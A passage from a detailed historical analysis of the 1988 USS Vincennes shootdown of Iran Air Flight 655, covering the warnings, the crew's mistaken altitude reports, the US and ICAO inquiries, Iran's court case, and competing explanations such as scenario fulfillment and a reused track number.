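At 10:24 Flight 655's pilot, Mohsen Rezaian, made a routine position report to Bandar Abbas as he climbed through 12,000 feet. The Vincennes was broadcasting another warning on the military frequency, and a voice in the background of the recording says "Standard missile, hit Standard missile", apparently telling the anti-air warfare coordinator which button to press. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05 (0654:05Z). The first missile left at 10:24:22 and hit the airliner at 10:24:43, eight nautical miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet.

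The table compares the recorded data with what people in the CIC said or later remembered. The figures for 10:19 come from the ship's taped warning, and the others come from the Aegis data in the Department of Defense inquiry. Ranges are in nautical miles.

| Time | Range | Altitude (ft) | Speed (knots) | IFF reply | Said or recalled in the CIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | not given | Mode III 6760 | Identification supervisor: Mode III 6675 |
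| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | Mode III 6760 | GW: 9,800 ft at 38 to 40 miles |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Mode III 6760 | Identification supervisor: 9,000 ft, Mode II 1100 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 353 | Mode III 6760 | Display operator: 8,000 ft and descending |
| 10:22 | 25 | 8,400 | 360 | Mode III 6760 | Military-frequency talker: 12,000 ft |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Mode III 6760 | Air controller: 7,700 ft at 15 miles |
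| 10:24:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | Mode III 6760 | Identification supervisor: 7,800 ft, 445 knots, descending |
| 10:24:22, launch | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | Mode III 6760 | Tactical information coordinator: 10,000 ft and descending |
| 10:24:43, hit | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | Mode III 6760 | Missile system supervisor: 7,000 ft at 6 miles |

These early recollections put the aircraft too high and the late ones put it too low, so together they describe a dive. The clearest case is the military-frequency talker, because his own voice is on tape. He testified that the aircraft peaked at 12,000 feet, began to lose height between 25 and 20 miles, and was at 7,800 feet at 10 miles, adding, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind". But the warnings on his frequency correctly gave its altitude as 7,000 feet at 10:21 and 9,000 feet a minute later, which means it was climbing.

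The speeds are weaker evidence of the aircraft's identity. The inquiry recorded that an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and that Iranian F-14s flew at 350 to 400 knots on patrol and 500 to 550 when intercepting. A recorded speed of about 380 knots could therefore belong to either an airliner or a patrolling fighter. The 445 to 450 knots that some of the crew remembered was too fast for this climb, although an Airbus cruises at about that speed.

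### What the warnings said

The inquiry's summary counts five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Cox and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives count seven military warnings and three civil ones. The civil totals are easy to reconcile, since the inquiry's log has three civil warnings from the Vincennes and one from the Sides. The log has only five military warnings, and the source of the other two is unclear.

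The military warnings were addressed to an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", then to an "Iranian fighter", and at 20 miles to an "Iranian F-14". An airliner's crew would not normally have heard any of them. Even if Rezaian had heard them, he would have had no reason to think the warnings to a fighter or an F-14 were meant for him.

The Vincennes sent three warnings on the civil frequency, addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. All three gave the aircraft's course and speed, and one gave its latitude and longitude. The last two gave the ship's bearing and distance and told the pilot he might be subject to defensive measures. One asked him to turn to 270 degrees, due west. None gave his flight number or his transponder code, although Aegis had the code from the first minute.

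The Sides made the only call that included the airliner's transponder code. At 10:23, about 40 seconds before the missile launch, its crew addressed the aircraft sending Mode III 6760, on a bearing of 204 degrees to the Vincennes at 31,000 yards. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy accepted in its report to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, that this was the only transmission a pilot could not have thought was meant for another aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported that ICAO's investigators also found only one request specific to the airliner.

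Nobody knows whether Rezaian heard the warnings. Under a September 1987 notice to airmen, aircraft over the Gulf were supposed to listen on the distress frequencies, and Crowe blamed the crew of Flight 655 for not doing so. Fogarty's team was more sympathetic. They thought Rezaian was probably not monitoring the distress frequency because he had to talk to approach control and the air traffic centre in Tehran as he climbed out of Bandar Abbas. They also called the Navy's standard warnings ambiguous, because a pilot could not tell which aircraft the ship meant. Reception was uneven too. The British warship Beaver, about 75 miles away, recorded the civil warnings, but an Italian ship in the same area did not hear them.

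ICAO found that the Vincennes had no means of hearing Rezaian's conversation with air traffic control either. The crew therefore missed the routine English-language exchanges of an airline flight, while they interpreted his silence on other frequencies as a sign of hostility.

### How much time Rogers had

An aircraft flying at 380 knots covers about 6.3 nautical miles a minute, or one every nine and a half seconds.

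Rogers had two distances in mind. He feared that an F-14 might carry Iran's Maverick missiles, which had a maximum range of 13 miles. Inside 10 miles, the ship's own defensive missiles became less likely to hit an attacker. The table shows how long the aircraft needed to reach each distance, assuming a steady 380 knots. It flew more slowly in the earlier minutes, so the first few times are slightly too short.

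| Point reached | Range (nautical miles) | Time to 13 miles | Time to 10 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW reports an F-14 to Bahrain | 32 | 3 min 0 s | 3 min 28 s |
| GW announces the plan to fire at 20 miles | 28 | 2 min 22 s | 2 min 51 s |
| "Possible COMAIR" | about 25 | 1 min 54 s | 2 min 22 s |
| Rogers lets the 20-mile line pass | 20 | 1 min 6 s | 1 min 35 s |
| Around the start of the coordinator's descent reports | about 15 | 19 s | 47 s |
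| Rogers turns the key | about 11.5 | already passed | 14 s |

The range for "possible COMAIR" is estimated from the altitude the officer remembered, and the range when the key was turned is calculated from the 12 miles recorded five seconds earlier.

The investigators' and reviewers' figures for the available time differ but are compatible, because they start from different points. Fogarty's team counted three minutes and 40 seconds from when Rogers first learned of a possible threat to when he decided to fire. Crowe wrote of less than five minutes, and Crist of a real decision window of under a minute. By the time the descent reports began, there was hardly time for more than a glance at a read-out. But two minutes earlier, when the officer called out "possible COMAIR", someone could have read the altitude several times and perhaps checked the timetable again.

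Rogers did not have those two minutes free because he was fighting the gunboats with one of his two main guns out of action. Crist recorded that Rogers considered the gunboats the more immediate danger. GW and the operators in air alley, whose main job was the aircraft, had time to check.

The missiles hit 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key, and the airliner flew about four miles in that time. To hit it at 13 miles with the same delay, he would have had to turn the key when it was about 17 miles away, less than half a minute after it crossed his 20-mile line. He waited longer and accepted some risk of a Maverick attack. The inquiry counted the wait in his favour, as a sign that he understood how serious the decision was.

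Rogers may have had slightly more time than he thought. The Maverick was guided by television, and the pilot had to keep the ship in sight. The inquiry's weather data put visibility at an estimated 8 to 10 miles, so an attacker might not have been able to use the missile's full range. If the attacker had to fire from 8 miles instead of 13, Rogers would have had roughly another half-minute after he turned the key. This is clear only in hindsight, however, and a captain could hardly risk his ship on a three-hour-old visibility estimate.

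### What the Sides saw

The Sides shared the Vincennes's tracks over Link 11 and followed the airliner with its own radar. Its captain, David Carlson, told the U.S. Naval Institute that his tactical action officer had informed him that the Vincennes had designated the track an F-14. Carlson said he looked at the console and saw an aircraft at around 3,000 feet and 350 knots, which he thought unremarkable. His crew had detected no radar signals from it and received no answer on the radio.

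The captain of the Sides ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft. In his experience, Iranian military aircraft turned for home when an American ship did this, but this one kept coming. He saw that it had climbed and sped up, and told his tactical action officer that it was not a threat. It was climbing and still slow, it was sending out no radar signals, and he knew of no F-14 that had ever attacked a ship. It was also well within range of the Sides's missiles if he was wrong.

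Cox and Rochlin both write that the crew of the Sides took the aircraft for an airliner, but by Carlson's own account he still accepted the F-14 report. He also had less cause for alarm than Rogers, because the aircraft was heading almost straight for the Vincennes but was going to pass the Sides at a distance. Carlson listed that distance among his reasons for being calm when he spoke to the Department of Defense inquiry.

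Accounts differ on when Carlson decided that the aircraft was not a threat. In the later account, he had done so before he heard Rogers announce at 10:21 the plan to fire at 20 miles. The inquiry's log puts the judgment at 10:23, when he noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the P-3. Both may be right, since Carlson says he went through the evidence again after the announcement. The announcement astonished him, and he wondered whether Rogers, with his Aegis system and intelligence team, "must know something I don't know".

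Some of Carlson's crew had already identified the airliner, but the information did not reach him in time. One operator remembered reading a code in the 6700s when the aircraft was at 7,000 feet, which would have been at about 10:21. He judged it to be a "haj flight", the crews' nickname for this regular Iranian service. He and a second man said they told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer in the room described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. According to Carlson, the specialists identified the code at almost the same instant the Vincennes fired.

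The men on the Sides also got the airliner's altitude and speed wrong. The tactical action officer remembered it at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots at a time when it was at 2,500 feet and 232 knots, and another man remembered 3,500 feet and 480 knots. But the recollections from the Sides in the inquiry's log all describe an aircraft climbing or flying high, and none describes a descent.

Carlson accepted part of the responsibility. He said that if his men had told him about the code, he might have called Rogers to say the contact looked like a commercial aircraft. He had doubts about the attack even without knowing about the code, but according to Cox, he assumed the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had, and did not pass on his assessment.

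## The official account of 1988 and its later corrections

At 10:49, about twenty-five minutes after its missiles hit, the Vincennes reported by radio that it had shot down an F-14. Eight minutes later the task force staff in Bahrain passed this on as a confirmed kill. By 18:15 the staff knew that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai, but they still called the target a probable F-14. The ship's written report at 20:00 described an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and sending a military code.

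The Pentagon's first public explanations repeated much of this. Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case before the International Court of Justice, collects several of them from the press. On 11 July *Aviation Week* reported Admiral Crowe's claim that the airliner had been flying at 450 knots, four or five miles outside the civil corridor. A Pentagon spokesman, Dan Howard, insisted that the Mode II signal could not have come from Bandar Abbas, but the official inquiry later suggested that it had. The first corrections came from the Navy's own evidence, the ship's data tapes, which contradicted most of these statements.

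### How the inquiry worked

General Crist ordered the inquiry on the day of the shootdown. He gave it to Rear Admiral Fogarty, the director of policy and plans on his staff at Central Command. The task force in the Gulf also answered to Crist, so Fogarty and the officers he was investigating served under the same general.

Fogarty reached Bahrain with five officers on the evening of 5 July, and they began interviewing the ships' crews the next day. The formal hearings ran from 13 to 19 July. Meanwhile, couriers had taken the tapes to the Navy laboratory at Dahlgren under a chain of custody. After a first analysis, the laboratory's engineers flew to Bahrain to help the team compare the data with the testimony.

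The two differed so much that Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They arrived after the hearings had closed, so no witness was questioned there about the specialists' explanation, which the inquiry called scenario fulfillment. The inquiry also had no flight recorder, wreckage or passenger list, although American diplomats had asked Iran for them.

Fogarty signed the Department of Defense inquiry's report on 28 July. He concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that nobody had been negligent, and that Aegis had worked as designed. But in his opinion, Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if he had relied solely on the data in his ship's computers. Fogarty did not blame Rogers for this, because the gunboats had left him very little time to check what his team told him.

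The report lists sixteen grounds for the decision to fire. The tapes contradict four of them: the Mode II reply, the loss of altitude, the turn towards the Elmer Montgomery and the manoeuvre into an attack position. Most of the others were true, including the take-off from a military airfield, the closing course and the silence on the radio. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the four false grounds mattered.

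### Crist, Crowe and the question of blame

Crist endorsed the report on 5 August and Crowe on 18 August, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved it the next day. Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all defended Rogers's decision, but they explained the errors differently.

| Question | Fogarty | Crist | Crowe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode II report | An operator linked another aircraft's reply to the airliner | It gave the crew a "positive, authoritative identification" | Not critical, since an attacker could send Mode III or nothing |
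| Reports of a descent | They "could have influenced the final decision" | GW's last report "may have been pivotal" | Unlikely to have settled the matter |
| GW's part | Radio duties left him less able to judge for himself | He did not check his own read-out | He or the anti-air warfare coordinator should confirm such reports |
| Iran's part | Shared responsibility | Accepted Fogarty's opinion | Principal responsibility |

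Crist's criticism of GW was the most specific. In the last minute and forty seconds, he wrote, GW told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft had left its flight path and was diving at the ship. By then the reports from the tactical information coordinator must have sounded "increasingly hysterical", but GW did not try to confirm them. Crist thought a quick look at the character read-out in front of GW would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

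A single glance should have been enough to make GW doubt the coordinator's report that the aircraft was descending from 11,000 feet. It would have shown him a height of about 12,000 feet, though not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake". He accepted that whether an aircraft was climbing or descending could be a significant indicator, but argued that one nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also cited Rogers's testimony that altitude was only one piece of information among many. Crist quoted another part of the same testimony, in which Rogers said his confidence in GW had confirmed to him that the aircraft was a threat. Neither statement shows what Rogers would have done if GW had reported a climb.

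The only proposed penalty to reach Carlucci was a letter of censure for Lieutenant Commander Lustig, who had served as GW. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the proposed censure was for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. Carlucci withdrew the letter. Rogers kept his command and retired in August 1991. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that he and key officers received medals for their conduct and everyone aboard the Vincennes and the Montgomery received a combat action ribbon.

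### Would the ship have fired anyway?

Crowe argued that the "assumed hostile" label alone would have obliged Rogers to act as he did. At the press conference on 19 August, he added that the mistakes, even taken together, did not change the picture "in a decisive way".

Rogers had some good reasons for his decision. He was fighting gunboats, the aircraft was flying almost straight at him from a military airfield, and nobody aboard it answered the radio. He could not see the aircraft, and he had been warned about suicide attacks. Even if every report from his crew had been accurate, he would still have had an unidentified aircraft ten miles away and almost no time left.

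But the "assumed hostile" label did not usually lead a ship to fire. The Vincennes applied it to two other Iranian aircraft that morning, a P-3 patrol plane and a C-130 transport, and fired at neither. These are weak comparisons, because the P-3's pilot had promised to stay clear and the C-130 was only just taking off. Other airliners are a better comparison. Iran's Memorial, citing ICAO, counts 28 other Iran Air flights between Bandar Abbas and Dubai or Sharjah in the month before the shootdown. Under the standing order, every flight that left Bandar Abbas should initially have been labelled "assumed hostile", and American ships let them all pass. The gun battle made 3 July different, but that means Crowe's argument has to depend on the battle rather than the label.

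The task force commander's consent is also hard to reconcile with Crowe's view. According to the inquiry, when the commander agreed to the engagement he considered that the Vincennes had identified an F-14, that the aircraft was inbound, and that he had told the ship to warn it. Without the F-14 identification, Rogers would have been asking him to approve firing on an unidentified aircraft in a civil air corridor. He might have agreed, but he would have had much more reason to ask questions.

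Crowe also assessed the errors one at a time, although some of them led to others. The Mode II report convinced the tactical information coordinator that he was tracking an F-14, and the inquiry thought he then began to distort the data. GW had accepted the F-14 identification early, which made a diving attack easier for him to believe. Without the Mode II report, the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" at 10:21 would have been suggesting an identification for an unknown aircraft instead of contradicting one that everyone around him accepted.

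Crowe was probably right that correcting the altitude in the last 20 or 30 seconds might not have stopped the launch. But the crew would probably have handled the aircraft differently from 10:20 onwards if they had known its correct altitude. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because his crew had detected no fighter radar, so he was still willing to delay when the evidence gave him reason to.

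### The international investigation

ICAO's governing council ordered its own investigation on 14 July, according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). Five experts produced the report, which is dated 7 November according to *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989). The council released a seven-page summary in December. Iran complained that the experts depended on the American inquiry for what had happened aboard the ships. But they had transcripts of the airliner's conversations with air traffic control, so they could describe the flight from the pilot's side.

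UPI (1988) reported that the summary counted seven military and four civil warnings. The flight crew knew that their company required them to monitor the civil distress frequency at all times over the Gulf. The investigators gave two possible reasons for the crew's silence: the crew may not have been listening early in the flight, or may not have realised that the calls were meant for them.

The investigators doubted that the airliner's crew could have quickly recognised that the calls were meant for them. The Vincennes gave the aircraft's speed over the ground, which can differ from the airspeed on a pilot's instruments. One call included a latitude and longitude that a pilot could hardly have worked out during a climb, and others gave a bearing and distance from a ship he could not see.

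Iran's Memorial places the clearest warning, from the USS Sides, 39 seconds before the aircraft was destroyed. But the range given in the call fits a time 39 seconds before the missile launch, or about a minute before impact. Captain Rezaian spent eleven seconds of that minute talking to air traffic control at Bandar Abbas.

Iran denied that the Vincennes and the Sides had sent the civil warnings, and argued that even if they had, the airliner's crew could not have heard and understood them. It pointed out that air traffic controllers listening on the frequency had heard nothing. HMS Beaver's record of the warnings is good evidence that the ships sent them, but it does not show how well a pilot could have heard them.

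ICAO also found that American warships did not coordinate with air traffic control, and that airways and approach routes were "not a consideration in warship positioning". As a result, ships had challenged airliners that were landing or climbing, when the pilots were busiest. Fogarty's team had already accepted that ships lacked current information about civil flights, but ICAO's finding put more of the responsibility on the people who decided where the ships went.

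Its evidence also weakens Crowe's case against Iran. Crowe called it "especially reprehensible" to let an airliner take off into a gunfight. Under Iran's "red alert" procedure, air traffic control could hold or recall flights during military activity, but no alert was in force on 3 July, and the controllers in Tehran and Bandar Abbas did not know about the fighting. The tower had cleared the crew to start their engines at 10:08, five minutes before the Vincennes opened fire. The Iranian military could perhaps have warned the tower in the four minutes between the first shots and take-off, and Fogarty noted that it had given such warnings in the past, but the pilot and the controllers had no apparent reason to stop the flight.

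In March 1989 the ICAO council adopted a resolution that deplored the "accidental destruction" of the airliner and attributed it to events and errors in identification. Iran had asked the council to condemn the United States, but the resolution did not do so. Iran's representative told the council that its decision was "only paving the way for future occurrences", the Los Angeles Times reported.

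### The charges against Rogers and his ship

The endorsements of the Department of Defense inquiry focused mainly on the last few minutes before the launch. Later critics asked why an Aegis cruiser had been chasing gunboats near the Iranian coast. David Carlson, captain of the Sides, raised this question publicly in a September 1989 *Proceedings* article, which Iran's Memorial quotes at length. He wrote of the Vincennes that restraint "was not her long suit", and his impression was that her crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do. The ship was already known as "Robo Cruiser" before the shootdown.

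The magazine's later article traces the nickname to 2 June, the second day of the ship's first Gulf patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a cargo ship to search it, which it had a legal right to do. Rogers took control of the Sides and ordered its captain at the time, Robert Hattan, to move in about 1,500 yards behind the frigate. Hattan protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed with him, released the Sides from Rogers's control and ordered the Vincennes to back off and observe.

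Carlson was not a neutral witness, because he had not told Rogers of his own doubts about the attack. But Hattan separately confirmed the account of 2 June. The formal investigation did not mention that day's events, although they were relevant to how Rogers judged risk.

"Sea of Lies", a Newsweek cover story by John Barry and Roger Charles, made the broader accusation in July 1992 that the Navy had covered up the ship's presence in Iranian waters. Crowe, by then retired, was called before the House Armed Services Committee, where he called the charge of a cover-up "patently false". But he conceded that the Aegis tapes showed the Vincennes crossing into Iranian territorial waters, and that the Navy knew the time of the crossing to the second.

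According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Vincennes crossed into Iranian waters at about 10:10 Iranian time, a minute before Rogers received permission to fire on the gunboats. The unclassified inquiry report omitted the crossing. ICAO's 1988 report placed the ship well inside Iranian waters, using navigation data from American naval officers, so the information had been public for years before Newsweek's story. Two of the ship's warnings to Flight 655, however, had described the Vincennes as operating in international waters.

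Crowe defended the crossing as innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to pass peacefully through a country's territorial sea, but that term poorly describes a cruiser heading into a gun battle. Asked whether he found fault with Rogers, Crowe said he had found no "malperformance of a criminal nature". The U.S. Naval Institute article points out that military law can hold a commander accountable for conduct that is not criminal.

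In *Storm Center* (1992), written with his wife, Sharon, Rogers described himself as cautious during the confrontation with the Iranian frigate, which he dated to 14 June, during his second patrol. He later agreed that 2 June was correct. He also wrote that just before firing on Flight 655 he asked his crew to verify its military transponder code again, and they reaffirmed it. The tapes show only the civil-compatible Mode III reply, but they do not contradict his account of what his crew told him.

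Rogers's explanations for going north are harder to reconcile. He said he wanted to cover the helicopter with his missiles, and he also told *Navy Times* that he lost radio contact with it beyond 15 miles. Both reasons could be true, but the helicopter could fly away from the gunboats at three times the ship's speed, and at about 19 miles it was already within range of his missiles. Rogers also continued to deny that he had been in Iranian waters, and in a television interview he called the dispute "a problem of semantics".

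Accounts also differ on how much danger the gunboats posed. Fogarty concluded that they had fired on both American ships, and Crowe's press conference included an account of bullets hitting the hull. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy's film shows the boats returning fire about 45 seconds after the Vincennes began shooting, with their shots landing hundreds of yards short. Later footage shows dents in the hull with the paint intact. Fogarty's team did not personally verify the damage Rogers reported, although the ship was at Bahrain during the inquiry.

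These corrections change how Rogers is judged more than they change the explanation of the crew's mistake. A captain who had approached more slowly, or stayed farther south, might have had more time and attention for the aircraft. But neither Rogers's aggressiveness nor the ship's position explains why a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending while his console showed it climbing.

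### Iran's case and the settlement

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. Iran's Memorial lists the dead by nationality: 254 Iranians, 13 citizens of the United Arab Emirates, 10 Indians, 6 Pakistanis, 6 Yugoslavs and 1 Italian. Sixty-five of the passengers were children or infants. Iran asked the court to declare that the United States had violated international law and to order compensation.

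Iran called the shootdown an international crime and rejected the American explanation that it was a mistake. It argued that a dozen operators could not all have misread simple figures on their consoles, and that the ship's own warnings had given the aircraft's correct, rising altitude. The warnings show that correct data was available and in use, but some of them also called the aircraft a fighter, so they are poor evidence that the crew knew it was an airliner. Iran also noted that the Montgomery had not treated the aircraft as hostile, but according to the inquiry, that ship never detected it on radar.

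The United States had offered to pay the victims' families voluntarily, without accepting legal liability, and it challenged the court's right to hear the case. The two governments settled before the court reached a decision, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000) records that the court removed the case from its list on 22 February 1996. The court did not rule on who was responsible.

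## Why the crew reported a descending aircraft

The investigations established that Flight 655 climbed until the missiles hit it, but they never settled why several men thought it was descending. Most of the reports of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator. According to the Department of Defense inquiry, he had reported correct ranges and altitudes until roughly 10:23:45, when the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Admiral Crowe noted that three other men supported the coordinator's account, but doubted that they had all reached the conclusion independently.

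The timing of the coordinator's reports is uncertain. The inquiry placed the first one between 15 and 12 miles. The coordinator testified that he reported a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9, and that he recalled no change in altitude between 15 miles and 11. The aircraft was about 11.5 miles away when Rogers turned the firing key. If the coordinator remembered the ranges exactly, his first report came a few seconds too late to affect the decision to fire. His memory was probably off by a mile or two, because GW remembered hearing continuous reports of a descent before the decision.

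There are four main explanations for the crew's report. Their expectations may have distorted what they saw, or they may have read another aircraft's data. They may have remembered the airliner's fall after the hit as if it had happened before the hit. Or someone may have confused one changing number with another. More than one of these explanations could be true.

### Scenario fulfillment

Rear Admiral Fogarty's team believed the Mode II report convinced the tactical information coordinator that he was tracking an F-14. He then "appears to have distorted data flow" by unconsciously making the evidence fit what he already believed, which the inquiry called scenario fulfillment. The inquiry also cited a social cause, since the coordinator had taken over the lead from the officer above him and everyone accepted his reports.

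The idea came from the Navy psychiatrist and physiologist whom Fogarty had called to Bahrain. General Crist's endorsement quotes their view that a mind convinced of one thing "may reject incongruent data". Crist found this the most reasonable explanation because the coordinator could not have been reporting what his read-out displayed, which would have been a steady climb. Crist also cited fatigue and the coordinator's fear that the senior officers, busy with the gunboats, were forgetting about the aircraft.

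Scenario fulfillment explains the direction of the crew's errors well. Crew members remembered the aircraft as lower and faster than it was, turning towards an American ship and sending a military code, all of which fit an attack. Random errors would have made the aircraft seem more dangerous in some reports and less dangerous in others.

The theory explains the timing less well. From about 10:20 the coordinator believed he was tracking an F-14, yet the inquiry found that he passed correct altitudes for the next three minutes. His second query of the transponder had also given him the correct Mode III reply, so his belief did not stop him from reading his instruments correctly then. A defender of the theory could answer that nobody expects an attacker to dive when it is still 30 miles away, so he would have strongly expected a descent only near the end. That is reasonable, but it also shows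 how easily the theory can be adjusted to fit an awkward fact.

The term also leaves open what happened at the console. The coordinator may have seen a rising number as a falling one, misread one figure and not questioned it because it made sense to him, or stopped looking and reported what he assumed was happening. The inquiry did not choose between these explanations and said only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

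### The psychologists and the medical team

On 6 October 1988 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Robert Helmreich, Richard Nisbett, Richard Pew and Paul Slovic testified before a House Armed Services Committee panel on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They concluded that "predictable failings in human judgement" under stress, compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported their warning that complicated devices often isolate the people who most need to talk to each other.

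Each operator on the Vincennes mostly watched his own screen, but a single mistaken report could reach most of the others in the room over the crowded voice net.

Fogarty's team could not reconcile the tapes with the crew's testimony and suggested stress as a possible reason. Ten weeks later, psychologists testifying before Congress cited Fogarty's report and treated stress as an established cause. Nancy Roberts, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992) that speculation had come to be treated as fact. The psychologists had not examined the crew and, according to Roberts, relied on the published inquiry and its endorsements. Their expertise made the suggestion more credible, but they had no new evidence about what the men at the consoles had seen.

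Roberts also drew attention to a contrary medical opinion. In his book *Storm Center*, Rogers recounts asking a Navy medical team how five people at five consoles could have seen something that the recorded data did not support, and he quotes their written reply. The team accepted that expectations can lead people to misinterpret data, but thought it "highly implausible" that five or more men, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all share the same distortion after viewing their displays for a significant time.

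Roberts treats this as the same team that had advised Fogarty. If so, the specialists gave two rather different opinions, the second after a three-day visit to the ship that ended on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty had signed his report. The second opinion also had a different purpose, which was to assess whether the crew were psychologically fit for further operations. The team found no sign of mental illness, but this is weak evidence against scenario fulfillment, which also occurs in healthy people. Their remark about the five men is a better objection, but it assumes that each man formed his impression from his own display.

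### Five reports from one source

The more of the five men who had checked their own displays, the more surprising it is that they were all wrong. In an example with invented numbers, an operator who reads his own display reports a descent 80% of the time when an aircraft is descending and 20% of the time when it is climbing. Before anyone speaks, the chance that the aircraft is descending is one in five, or odds of 1 to 4.

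A report of a descent is then four times as likely if the aircraft is descending as if it is climbing. One report therefore multiplies the odds of a descent by four, raising them from 1:4 to 1:1. If five men check separately and all report a descent, their reports multiply the original odds by 4^5, or 1,024, raising them to 256:1.

Now suppose only one man always checks his display. Nine times out of ten, each of the other four repeats what he has heard, and otherwise he reads his own display. After hearing a report of a descent, he will report one himself 98% of the time if the aircraft is descending (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) and 92% of the time if it is climbing (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). His agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a descent by only 0.98 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.07. Agreement from all four multiplies them by about 1.29.

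| Invented case | Chance that all five report a descent if the aircraft is climbing | Chance that the aircraft is descending after all five report it |
|---|---|---|
| All five check separately | 0.03% (about 1 in 3,000) | 99.6% |
| One checks and four usually repeat him | 14% (about 1 in 7) | 56% |
| One checks and four always repeat him | 20% (1 in 5) | 50% |

The shared error is very unlikely in the top row and fairly ordinary in the other two. The same arithmetic applies to Rogers and GW, who had good reason to take the agreement of several people seriously but could not tell how many of them had checked for themselves.

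The testimony suggests that many of the crew who reported a descent had not seen one themselves. In the Department of Defense inquiry's log, GW, the man who wrote the ship's situation reports and another operator all remember hearing about a descent, not seeing one. The man broadcasting on the military distress frequency said he had announced over another circuit, net 12, that the contact was "decreasing", without giving a track number. He said the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator had also noticed it and said so aloud. The man broadcasting on the civil frequency did not recall hearing about a descent on net 12.

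An air controller is the best candidate for an independent witness. He said he looked at the aircraft's data four times and remembered 9,000 feet at 30 miles on his third look and 7,700 feet at 15 miles on his fourth. The system was tracking the aircraft at about 11,000 feet by then. But he also said that shortly before the missiles hit, he had written down the same mistaken Mode II and Mode III codes that the identification supervisor remembered. He may have heard those codes from others, and his altitudes may have come from them too.

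### The reused track number

Rogers believed that his crew had read real data from the wrong aircraft. He explained this to Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain writing her thesis under Roberts's supervision. As Dotterway reports it, the sequence went as follows:

1. The Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474, from its own block of 4400 to 4576.
2. The frigate Sides, whose block was 3400 to 3576, reported the same aircraft as 4130. It briefly dropped off the link, came back and reported the aircraft as 4131. Both numbers were outside its block.
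3. The computers on the Vincennes merged the tracks under 4131 and released 4474 for reuse.
4. Over the Gulf of Oman, a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was descending and speeding up as it reported to a radar plane. The destroyer Spruance gave it the number 4474.
5. The British warship Manchester joined the link that the Vincennes was using and brought the A-6's track with it.
6. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the aircraft's symbol. He got the A-6's data and reported a contact descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

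The tapes confirm that an operator at console FC-1 selected track number 4474 for five seconds during the minute from 10:22. His read-out would have shown an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. In the inquiry's log, FC-1 is the only console that selected 4474 after the airliner's track number changed.

So the old number was back in the system, assigned to a different aircraft, at about the time Rogers described, and someone on the Vincennes called it up. The inquiry's published opinions do not discuss this, stating only that Link 11 never had two aircraft numbered 4131 at once and that a "crossover" therefore did not occur. That rules out one computer fault, but an operator could still have used an out-of-date number.

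Dotterway thought the remembered speeds gave further support. Two men recalled the aircraft flying much faster than the airliner did, at speeds within a few knots of the A-6's.

| Source | Speed (knots) | Altitude (feet) | Range (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapes: the airliner at 10:23 | 371 | 11,230 | 16 |
| Tapes: the new 4474 at 10:22 | 448 | 11,900 | 110 |
| Rogers: the answer to his question | 459 | 12,000 | not given |
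| Civil-frequency talker's recollection | 450 | 7,800 | 15 |
| Identification supervisor's recollection | 445 | 7,800 | about 11 |

The speed the two men remembered matches the A-6's strikingly well, and scenario fulfillment does not predict that match. But the altitude they remembered was not the A-6's, and they placed the aircraft at ranges that fit only the airliner. The ship's written report that evening also gave 7,800 feet and 445 knots, so their recollections may not be independent of it or of each other.

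Dotterway's statistical argument is less convincing. She collected 18 altitudes remembered by 12 men and calculated the correlation between altitude and time, which runs from −1 for a perfect downward line to +1 for a perfect upward one, with 0 meaning no linear trend. For all 18, the correlation was −0.49, a fairly loose downward trend. She then removed two altitudes that seemed out of place and those that were reasonably close to the airliner's true altitude, generally within 2,000 feet. The correlation for the remaining nine was −0.84, which she took as a sign that eight men had been watching a second, descending aircraft.

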